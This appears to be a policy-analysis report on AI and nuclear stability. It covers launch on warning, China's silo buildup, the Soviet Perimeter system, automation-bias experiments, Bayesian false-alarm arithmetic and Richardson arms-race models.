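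The danger of dispersal depends mostly on timing. If launchers leave their garrisons only in a crisis, the move resembles the mobilisations of 1914, and the rival has to decide quickly what it means. A state can avoid this by keeping some launchers on the road all the time, but that wears out vehicles and causes more accidents. Concealment and decoys are the least destabilising options because they don't reduce anyone's time to decide, although they also prevent effective inspection.

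Launch on warning is most useful to a state that relies on silos and least useful to one with submarines at sea, whose crews can wait for proof of an attack. But American submarines still need an order to fire, and Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, argued that American retaliation depends on a vulnerable command system. It also judged launch on warning unsafe because the command and warning systems may not be reliable enough for it.

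A state whose nuclear command is vulnerable can delegate launch authority to commanders in advance, a practice called *pre-delegation*. This makes retaliation more likely but also raises the risk of a wrongful launch, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each commander with launch authority has a 20 percent chance of surviving an attack with usable weapons, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching wrongly during a crisis. With one such commander, the chance of retaliation is 20 percent. With five it is 67 percent, and with 20 it is 99 percent, but going from one commander to 20 also raises the chance of a wrongful launch from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. Specialists call the difficulty of meeting both requirements the always/never problem, because weapons should always fire on a legitimate order and never without one. Governments can reduce the problem by letting the authority take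 effect only if commanders lose contact with the capital.

States can automate their nuclear forces to very different degrees. Horowitz describes a modest example, the American Emergency Action Message system, which automatically sends the launch order to dispersed commanders once a person activates it. At the other extreme, a computer would determine from its own sensors whether an attack had occurred. Its developers would have to train it on simulations because there have been too few real nuclear attacks to learn from.

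### China's early-warning counterstrike

China is the main current example of a nuclear state changing its posture. For decades it had a small force and a policy of no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only if another state had used them first. It is now developing what American officials call an early-warning counterstrike, which is close to launch on warning.

Anyone with satellite images or tracking data can see some of the evidence. China has built about 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020. 19FortyFive, a defence website, reports that China test-launched two missiles from training silos in September 2023. The US Department of Defense's latest *Annual Report to Congress*, published in December 2025, says that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. It also lists large warning radars and two more Huoyan-1 satellites.

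The department marks some of its judgments about the military significance of these developments as inferences. The satellites "likely" carry infrared sensors, which detect the heat of a launch. China has "likely" loaded more than 100 of the silos, and "probably" made progress towards the counterstrike capability in 2024. Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the department's report, which is shorter than its predecessors, now concentrates on new information. Older judgments missing from it may therefore still stand.

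The silos' vulnerability helps to explain the posture. If each attacking warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, one warhead per silo would leave about 32 of the 320 silos intact, and two per silo would leave about three. The missiles inside can therefore be relied on for retaliation only if they can launch before the attack arrives.

Whether China could launch its missiles in time depends on how much proof of an attack it requires. Its satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so that leaves roughly 25 minutes. The United States guards against false alarms by requiring evidence from two kinds of sensor, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. China's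 radars could provide a second source, but they detect a warhead only once it is within some thousands of kilometres. At twenty times the speed of sound, a warhead covers 3,000 km in a little over seven minutes. Waiting for radar confirmation could therefore use up most of the time gained from the satellites.

The decision would also take time. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, says that both the Communist Party's top committee and the Central Military Commission must agree before China's nuclear forces go on alert or launch. They could hardly meet and deliberate in seven minutes, so they would have to act on the satellite warning alone, prepare their consent in advance, or delegate the decision. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is likely adopting the posture but is uncertain how much delegation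 and verification it will involve, and the danger depends on both.

Launch on warning fits the wording of China's no-first-use policy, since the enemy would have fired first, but if the warning were false, China would have started the nuclear war.

Outsiders know least about China's motives for its buildup. Zhang (2026), drawing on Chinese-language sources, argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China has always sized its force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and Beijing stopped building once it could hit Soviet cities. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary and worried that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to strike back. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar whose views Cheng summarises, also sees the buildup as a response to American actions that Beijing thinks undermine stability.

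Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on domestic politics. In a 2024 Carnegie study, he linked China's growing interest in launching under attack to its ambition for a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system", and questioned whether Beijing still wants only nuclear stability. According to Cheng, Zhao believes the circle around Xi Jinping has become more closed and more dependent on loyalty, which leaves less room for debate about nuclear restraint. Other analysts think China wants a freer hand in a war over Taiwan.

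A state that feared for its retaliatory force would want quick launch, but so would a state that wanted the same equipment as the other great powers, so China's posture alone is not enough to identify its motive. Chinese writings do not settle the question either, because Zhao doubts that expert discussion influences Xi. Survivability is the best-supported motive, since it explains why China is building warning sensors and silos together, but it may not be the only one.

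China shows how a state can respond to doubts about its second strike, whatever causes them, but it is not yet a case of a state responding to AI. According to Zhang, its leaders set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, well before today's AI models. AI may improve the American capabilities they fear.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further than launch on warning. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, combined delegation with automation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) describes a sequence that began only after people had activated the system. Sensors for radiation, ground shock and air pressure monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If it did not, the leaders were presumed dead, and launch authority passed to a junior official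 in a protected bunker.

In this version, a human makes the final decision. The more common account, in which rockets broadcast the launch order, is less reassuring, because an officer who receives an order has less reason to hesitate than one who receives permission. Whether Perimeter ever entered full service is still disputed, though *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states without qualification that Moscow deployed it. Much of the public evidence comes from former Soviet officials, including interviews from 1990 and 1993. Some form of the system may still be active.

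Perimeter may have made the Cold War safer by reducing the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who can retaliate only while alive has to decide within minutes whether an alarm is real. If his forces will retaliate even after he is killed, he can wait to see whether any warheads explode.

Its safety depended on requiring two conditions at once. If a false reading of an explosion and a broken link to the leadership each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring during an activation, and they were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But a single accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow would have met both conditions without an enemy attack.

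### Which states would automate

Horowitz's 2026 article makes the most developed argument about which states might follow the Soviet example. He begins by arguing that armed forces are cautious because they want their weapons to work, and leaders because they want to keep control of escalation. An unreliable automated system has little to offer a state that is confident it can retaliate without one, but more to offer a state that fears losing its leaders or weapons in the first minutes of an attack. Horowitz therefore expects that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces.

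He thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be tempted. American behaviour fits the argument so far. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use, and in 2016 the general in charge of the bomber force said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21.

Russia is a difficult case for the theory because it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers despite having a large and varied nuclear force. Horowitz argues that Russia feels weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. That is plausible, but it adds a second variable. If a state may automate either because it doubts its second-strike capability or because it relies heavily on nuclear weapons, few cases could contradict the theory.

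Horowitz adds that autocrats, who often distrust their own officers, may prefer a machine to a chain of people because it cannot refuse an order or join a coup. China may offer evidence both for and against this. Xi has replaced senior commanders of the missile force with loyal outsiders, which makes it hard to imagine him delegating launch authority to its officers, yet his government has affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz also considers the pace of technical progress, and sees the greatest risk when it is moderate, because enthusiasm is then high enough for deployment but serious flaws remain. Slow progress gives armed forces nothing they would want to field, and fast progress may soon give them something reliable.

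Even an insecure state has to trust the technology before using it. Horowitz expects that trust to follow the three stages of his life cycle for new technologies: overconfidence, excessive distrust and *calibration*, when experience brings expectations into line with performance. In 2003, overconfidence led crews of American Patriot missile batteries to rely on a faulty identification system and fire on friendly aircraft. In the American Civil War, excessive distrust led Union generals to prefer familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loaders and repeaters were available.

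In the first stage, nuclear officers who trust AI too much could accept a false warning. In the second, officers who trust it too little might ignore a good system that could have exposed one. Horowitz accepts that slightly too much distrust may be useful in attack warning, and that an accident can set back adoption. Together, his two arguments imply that the worst case is a state that trusts its software too much and doubts its ability to retaliate.

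Nuclear warning may never reach the last stage. Warning officers can learn how often a program raises false alarms, but without real attacks they cannot learn how reliably it would recognise one. Each major software update would also make some of their experience out of date.

To test the argument about confidence properly, researchers would need a government's own estimate of how much of its force would survive an attack, made before it decided whether to automate. Inferring its confidence from the decision would be circular. Soviet archives might show whether interest in Perimeter rose and fell with fear of losing the leadership. If the argument is right, China should become less tempted by automation as its force becomes harder to destroy. Comparisons between countries make it hard to separate the effects of security from those of democracy, because Britain, France and the United States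 are both secure and democratic while North Korea is neither. To test the three stages, researchers could give warning officers a program of known accuracy, repeat the exercise over several years, and count how often the officers accept its errors and reject its correct warnings.

### Automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. A government could also announce an automated system to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. The prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching unless someone programmed it to take that into account. A leader might therefore make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the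 window.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version humans keep control of the launch order, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the arrangement. The table shows the effect of the automated version compared with the human-controlled one.

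| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Expectation of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference (about 39% in both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

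In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the human one. However, the wording was stark and included a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The second experiment dropped that sentence, and the effect on support for defiance was no longer statistically significant.

The August article for *War on the Rocks* describes automated threats as more credible and more effective. This is only half right for the MPs, who became less willing to defy Putin but no more convinced that he would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. They proposed both explanations after seeing the result. Each MP read both versions, which makes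 better use of a small sample but could have let some of them guess what the researchers were testing. The difference of nine points among 117 people amounts to about ten people.

The experiments also leave out the largest practical obstacle, proving that the system exists. In a real crisis, Putin would have to convince NATO that he had switched it on and could not quietly switch it off. The results are reasonable evidence that some people would find an automated threat more frightening. They are weaker evidence that it would change a government's decision, and some participants seem to have thought Putin was bluffing whether or not the threat was automated. Support for defying him was between 42 and 47 percent in the first experiment.

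### National ideas of deterrence

Russia was a natural choice for the scenario because of Perimeter, its broad idea of deterrence and its nuclear doctrine. Russian strategists use *sderzhivanie*, their word for deterrence, more broadly than Western strategists use theirs. It means holding an opponent back, and it can include non-nuclear pressure and limited force once a war has begun. Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. It also allows one if Russia has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing its border.

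If the United States acquired AI-directed drones and conventional missiles that could find and destroy mobile launchers, American commanders might see them as a way to win a conventional war without nuclear weapons. Russian planners, who worry about a massive attack from the air and space, could see their use as the start of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces. They would then have reason to disperse launchers or prepare to launch on warning before any nuclear weapon had been used.

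The layout of Russia's forces adds to the problem. Its nuclear and conventional forces share bases, which a Carnegie Endowment volume on entanglement attributes to cost and administrative convenience. An American who assumed that Moscow had placed them together to deter conventional strikes would be mistaken. An attack on Russia's warning radars could also be misread. A study for the Carnegie Endowment (2018) points out that the United States might attack these radars in a conventional war to protect its satellites, because the radars also track objects in space, and that Moscow could take this for the first step of a nuclear attack. A state that relies on launch on warning would find the loss of its radars especially alarming.

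Chinese and American officials also disagree about which nuclear policies are threatening. According to Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Chinese analysts consider a nuclear strategy aggressive if it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats or aims to win a nuclear war. By that standard, software for tracking Chinese launchers looks like preparation to win a nuclear war. Washington sees the ability to destroy an enemy's missiles as a sensible way to limit damage to the United States. American strategists tend to assume that any nuclear power will use its weapons for coercion, so they see a threat in Chinese measures that Beijing describes as protecting its ability to retaliate.

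National ideas about deterrence explain only part of how threatened states operate their nuclear forces. The fear of losing a retaliatory force produces similar measures in very different states. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the United States and Russia both developed the means to launch on warning despite thinking about deterrence differently. National ideas seem to have more influence on which foreign capabilities make a state fear for its retaliatory force. Russia may treat a conventional drone that finds launchers as a nuclear threat long before the United States does.

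## How faster warnings and automated advice affect a crisis

A state that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. The warning passes through sensors, software, officers and advisers before it reaches a leader, and AI can affect it at every stage.

### From sensor to leader

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces an American missile warning from detection to a possible launch order. Infrared satellites will probably detect the missiles first, radars pick them up later, and software combines the readings. Officers then hold a series of conference calls with the president, the defense secretary and senior commanders. Participants assess the data in the early calls, confirm the attack and consider options in later ones, and oversee how any launch order is sent in the final one. All this may have to happen within 15 to 30 minutes, or far less if a nearby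 submarine fires the missiles.

| Stage | How AI could help | How AI could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | It recognises a launch sooner or rules out a false track | It learns from poor or doctored data and reports a launch that never happened |
| Combining sensors | It compares satellite and radar readings in seconds | It turns conflicting readings into one confident score and hides the conflict |
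| Assessment | It finds relevant intelligence that analysts would miss | It leaves out political context that officers would have considered |
| Options | It quickly works out what each response would involve | It offers a short menu that omits waiting or negotiating |
| Decision | It leaves more minutes for consultation | It encourages a quick decision because an answer is ready |

Suppose software cuts the time officers need to assess a warning from eight minutes to three. If the deadline for a decision stays the same, the president gains five minutes and could use them to consult more people, as Hays suggests. That gain disappears if the armed forces set the deadline five minutes earlier, or if the enemy fields missiles that arrive five minutes sooner. Some delays are also deliberate. Hays points out that the electronic locks on American warheads were meant to slow the process and leave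 room for human oversight.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial, warns that commanders under pressure may choose from a list of options that software has drawn up and overlook more creative solutions. The list may also favour the use of force. Language models used battlefield nuclear weapons in nearly all of one researcher's simulated crises, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*.

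Much of the AI that influences a nuclear decision may lie outside the nuclear command system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, worries most about software in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems. For example, an image-recognition program might mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers, and a language model might then summarise its output for an intelligence report. By the time an adviser quotes the report to the president, neither of them may know that software made the original judgment. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

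### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends on how likely an attack was beforehand as well as on how good the warning system is, so even an excellent system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a system detects practically every attack and gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, 100 million ordinary days would include about 100 real attacks and 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of the alarms would be real.

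In a crisis, the chance of attack might rise to one in a thousand per day. Over 100 million such days, there would be 100,000 attacks and still only about 10,000 false alarms, so about 91 percent of alarms would be real. The chance that an alarm is real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the chance of attack that day, d is the chance of detecting it, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The table applies this formula to four levels of tension and three warning systems, with d close to 1.

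| Chance of attack that day | One sensor, one false alarm in 10,000 days | One sensor, one false alarm in 100,000 days | Two independent sensors agree, each with one false alarm in 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% | over 99.99% |

If leaders come to believe an enemy attack is more likely, an alarm they would have judged almost certainly false can seem probably true, even though the sensor hasn't changed. Their estimate of that likelihood is largely a guess, since there is no record of nuclear attacks from which to calculate it. If they put the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will think an alarm is 91 percent likely to be real when the true figure is 9 percent.

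This is a serious problem for launch on warning. A leader who fired on a single alarm would be wrong about 99 times in 100 on an ordinary day, and would still start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven in the crisis. A crisis may also make false alarms more frequent, because both sides move forces, test equipment and probe each other's networks. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 91 percent to about 50 percent.

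A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. But if one false alarm in every hundred fools both sensors, their agreement on an ordinary day means only about a 50 percent chance of a real attack, rather than the 99 percent it would mean if their errors were independent. AI could undo some of the protection that the United States gets from requiring both satellite and radar evidence. If one program interprets both sets of readings, or if two programs learned from the same simulated launches, an officer would see two confirmations that really rest on one judgment.

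Better software could make warning much safer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Northrop Grumman program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. In the illustration, a tenfold cut in false alarms would mean about one every 270 years. Leaders might become more likely to act on the remaining alarms, but the risk of a mistaken launch would still fall as long as they were less than ten times as likely to act on each one. Nobody could confirm such a low rate of false alarms from experience, because that would take centuries.

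The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 shows why officers need to see more than a warning system's conclusion. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, received a warning that five American missiles were on their way. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he doubted it because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and because he knew the warning system was new. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Unusual sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

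Petrov's first reason, that the warning showed only five missiles, was itself evidence. If a false alarm were 50 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles, that detail would cut the chance of a real attack in the crisis example from 91 percent to about 17. A program that reported only "attack, high confidence" would have hidden it. A better program might have taken the number of missiles into account, if its designers had thought to include it. The episode does not prove that human judgment is reliable, since another officer might have followed the procedure, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking it.

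### Each side's fear of the other

Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack can raise the estimated chance of an attack even if neither side wants war. Suppose one side disperses its launchers as a precaution, the other takes this as a sign of attack and raises its alert level, and the first side then reacts to the alert. If each of three such rounds multiplies a government's estimate by ten, an estimate that starts at one in a million reaches one in a thousand, and the probability that an alarm is real rises from 1 percent to 91 percent.

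AI surveillance could speed up these rounds by reporting within minutes that the first launcher has left its garrison. It could also calm both sides by showing that most launchers have not moved. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether some launchers were already on the road before the crisis.

With automated warning, a government facing a rival that launches on warning must also consider that the rival's software may raise a false alarm and that the rival may believe it. Improving the rival's warning system would therefore make both countries safer. But neither can easily tell whether the other's software has improved, and the rival might use the same skills to find the first country's launchers.

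### Whether people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject output that they ought to believe. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

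*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias in national security, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. When the advice was attributed to AI, the estimated chance that they changed it was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Reliance on AI seems to rise with a little knowledge and fall with a lot. Some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake.

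Kahn and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
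| The same error as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimates are more useful than the better-known 3.9 and 9.0 percent because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. By these estimates, when the AI was wrong, it misled cadets about one time in twelve and members of the public nearly one time in five. The study treats the figures in the last row as algorithm aversion, but they probably exaggerate distrust. They seem to include rounds in which participants had nothing to change because the AI agreed with their first answer. The number of rounds counted is about what one would expect if those rounds were included.

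Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This is encouraging, and military education may be part of the reason. But the cadets all came from one country and took part three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The study cannot separate the effects of education, country and familiarity with AI.

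Nuclear warning would be a harder test because a warning officer sees only what the sensors and software report, whereas the cadets could look at the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers would therefore find it especially hard to doubt a warning program that failed after being right for ten years. Keeping a human in the loop does not necessarily help. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* cites research in which people made less effort when they shared a task with a machine, as people often do when they share one with colleagues.

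Evidence on more senior people is more limited. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States draws its future generals and admirals. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 when an AI system had the highest precision in the survey and 0.59 when it had the lowest. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, although Shanahan's argument suggests that errors in intelligence may be the hardest for a nuclear decision-maker to notice. The survey measured stated trust and did not test whether the officers would follow bad advice.

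*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which participants accepted AI advice when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it otherwise. One workshop is weak evidence, but if leaders behave the same way, AI will do little to correct a government that already expects an attack, and may make it more certain.

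### Shared equipment and automatic reactions

*Entanglement* is the sharing of sensors, communications, bases or weapons between nuclear and conventional forces. Hays describes American military communications satellites that can carry nuclear orders but mostly carry conventional traffic. The American sensors that detect nuclear explosions are mainly on GPS satellites, which also guide conventional weapons. Washington could interpret a conventional attack on either kind of satellite as the start of a nuclear attack, and Moscow could interpret a conventional attack on its warning radars the same way.

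AI targeting could make an attacker more likely to hit a target with a nuclear role by mistake, because it increases the number of targets. Suppose one target in 500 has a nuclear role that the attacker does not know about. A staff that approves 50 targets a day would approve one of these every ten days on average, while a staff that approves 1,000 would approve two a day and have less time to examine each target. Software could also reduce the risk by checking every proposed target against a list of nuclear sites, but the list would include only the sites that the attacker knows about.

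Rival automated systems could also trigger each other to escalate. For example, one country's air-defence software might switch on more radars whenever it detects more enemy drones, while the other country's software sends more drones whenever it detects more radars. Each program would be working as designed, but together they could turn a routine patrol into something like the start of an air campaign before either commander understood why. Johnson argues that operations at machine speed could make such cycles of action and reaction harder for commanders to shape. The danger is plausible, but the case for it rests more on reasoning than on documented crises. Designers could reduce it by limiting how far a system may escalate without a person's approval.

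Even one machine's behaviour may be hard to interpret. If an armed drone crosses a border and fires, its commander may have ordered the attack, the software may have failed, or an intruder may have taken control. The country under attack sees the same explosion in each case. An apology does not settle the matter, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Grounding every similar drone would be more convincing, because the owner would lose the use of them. The owner could also hand over the drone's records, but these might reveal military secrets, and the other side might suspect forgery. The owner itself may not know the cause for hours or days, so a hotline call in the first few minutes might not help much.

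Crewed weapons raise the same difficulty, as the loss of the U-2 over Cuba showed. But investigators can question an officer, and governments have much more experience of how officers disobey or misunderstand orders than of how autonomous weapons fail.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, used drones to damage each other for the first time. The fighting began after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. According to Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), India attacked nine sites on 7 May, using cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, and probably lost several aircraft to Pakistani defences. The two countries exchanged drone and missile attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May.

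India's targets became more sensitive as the fighting continued. Its drones struck Pakistani radars on 8 May, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. On 10 May, Indian missiles and drones targeted several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, according to a Pakistani military spokesman quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld places the base just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. An Indian officer said the attack had hit an operations command centre there. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended.

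The Arms Control Association's 2026 editorial warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, then says that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. It gives no source, and the more detailed accounts do not support the claim. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* says that India reportedly used loitering munitions, drones that circle until they dive onto a target, on 7 May, but in strikes on alleged terrorist camps near the border. India also hit the Nur Khan air base, which is alarming because the base is close to a nuclear headquarters. But that does not establish that the base was itself nuclear infrastructure, or that any weapon chose its own target there.

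Nur Khan is better evidence for *inadvertent escalation*, in which a state acts deliberately but crosses a line it did not know its opponent had drawn. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, distinguishes this from accidental escalation, which results from an unplanned event such as a technical failure. Better machines can prevent some accidents, but they do little to stop states from misunderstanding each other's intentions.

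McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. She concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. In terms of the false-alarm example, both sides probably still thought a nuclear attack unlikely, so they would have found a false alarm easier to disbelieve. The same confidence encouraged them to take larger risks with conventional weapons.

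How much control India and Pakistan had is uncertain. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* describes much of the fighting as improvised and the battlefield as at times "frighteningly opaque", and casts doubt on later claims that the two sides managed the conflict carefully. Clary finds that both tried to limit escalation and had some success, although each sometimes surprised the other. They agreed to the ceasefire over a hotline between their directors of military operations, after diplomacy by the United States and others.

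### Decision support in use in 2026

Armed forces now use AI decision support in wars, mainly to find and select conventional targets. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using it in an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that once took hours or days. Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine uses several programs to combine battlefield data and suggest actions. According to Axios, American forces also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in the January 2026 raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.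 xAI has agreed to let the military use its language model, Grok, in classified systems.

A faster targeting process leaves less time to catch bad intelligence, whether the error came from a person or a program. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Her example is the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

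There is much less evidence of AI in nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work at the Pentagon, though work on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack continues. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also says that armed forces are adopting AI quickly, but not for nuclear decisions.

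That is more reassuring about who gives the order than about the information that person will have. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions and saw opportunities to adopt it in the "nuclear systems architecture". In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was planning software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and identify missile threats, according to Agahi. Such software would have no authority to launch anything, but it could shape the first report officers see when deciding whether to wake the president.

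## Arms build-ups, missile defences and the nuclear choices of allies

When a state builds more weapons because it fears for its nuclear forces, its rival has to decide whether they are a precaution or a threat. The rival can easily misread them, because a warhead meant for retaliation can also destroy a silo. No force is completely safe, but *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) argues that leaders, especially American ones, dislike accepting that their own country is not completely safe. They therefore look for ways to destroy or intercept the rival's weapons, which gives the rival a reason to build more.

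Better tracking and better missile defence multiply each other's effect. Suppose a state wants 20 warheads to reach their targets after it has been attacked. If the attacker can destroy a share c of the state's warheads and intercept a share d of the rest, the state needs 20 / ((1 − c)(1 − d)) warheads. With c at 80 percent and no missile defence, it needs 100. If new software raises c to 90 percent, it needs 200, and if the attacker can also intercept half of the surviving warheads, it needs 400.

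The attacker now faces 400 warheads instead of 100. If its software and interceptors fail in a war, so that it destroys only half the force and intercepts nothing, 200 warheads will reach it instead of 50. It therefore has good reason to see the additional warheads as a threat, even if its rival built them only to preserve its existing ability to retaliate.

### When the cycle stops and when it grows

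Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described this cycle between the world wars with two equations. If x and y are the two states' arsenals, then each year

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, while a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The constants g and h cover everything that would make the states arm regardless of each other's weapons, such as ambition or a powerful arms industry. The arsenals level off if ab is greater than kl, and grow without limit if kl is greater than ab. In the table, two identical states start with 100 weapons each, a and b are 0.2, and g and h are 20.

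| Year | Weak reaction (k and l are 0.1) | Strong reaction (k and l are 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 |
| 5 | 141 | 283 |
| 10 | 165 | 578 |
| 20 | 188 | 1,818 |

The weakly reacting states level off at 200 weapons each, while the strongly reacting ones add more every year. Because the condition depends on the product of k and l, restraint by one state can be enough to end the race. If k is 0.3 and l is 0.1, the arsenals level off at 1,000 and 600 weapons, so a race can end at a very high level.

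AI could make a stable pair of states unstable in two ways. Software that makes each enemy weapon more dangerous raises k and l. Cheap AI-designed hardware, which Pimpale expects, lowers a and b. If a and b fell below 0.1, even the weakly reacting states would build up arms without limit.

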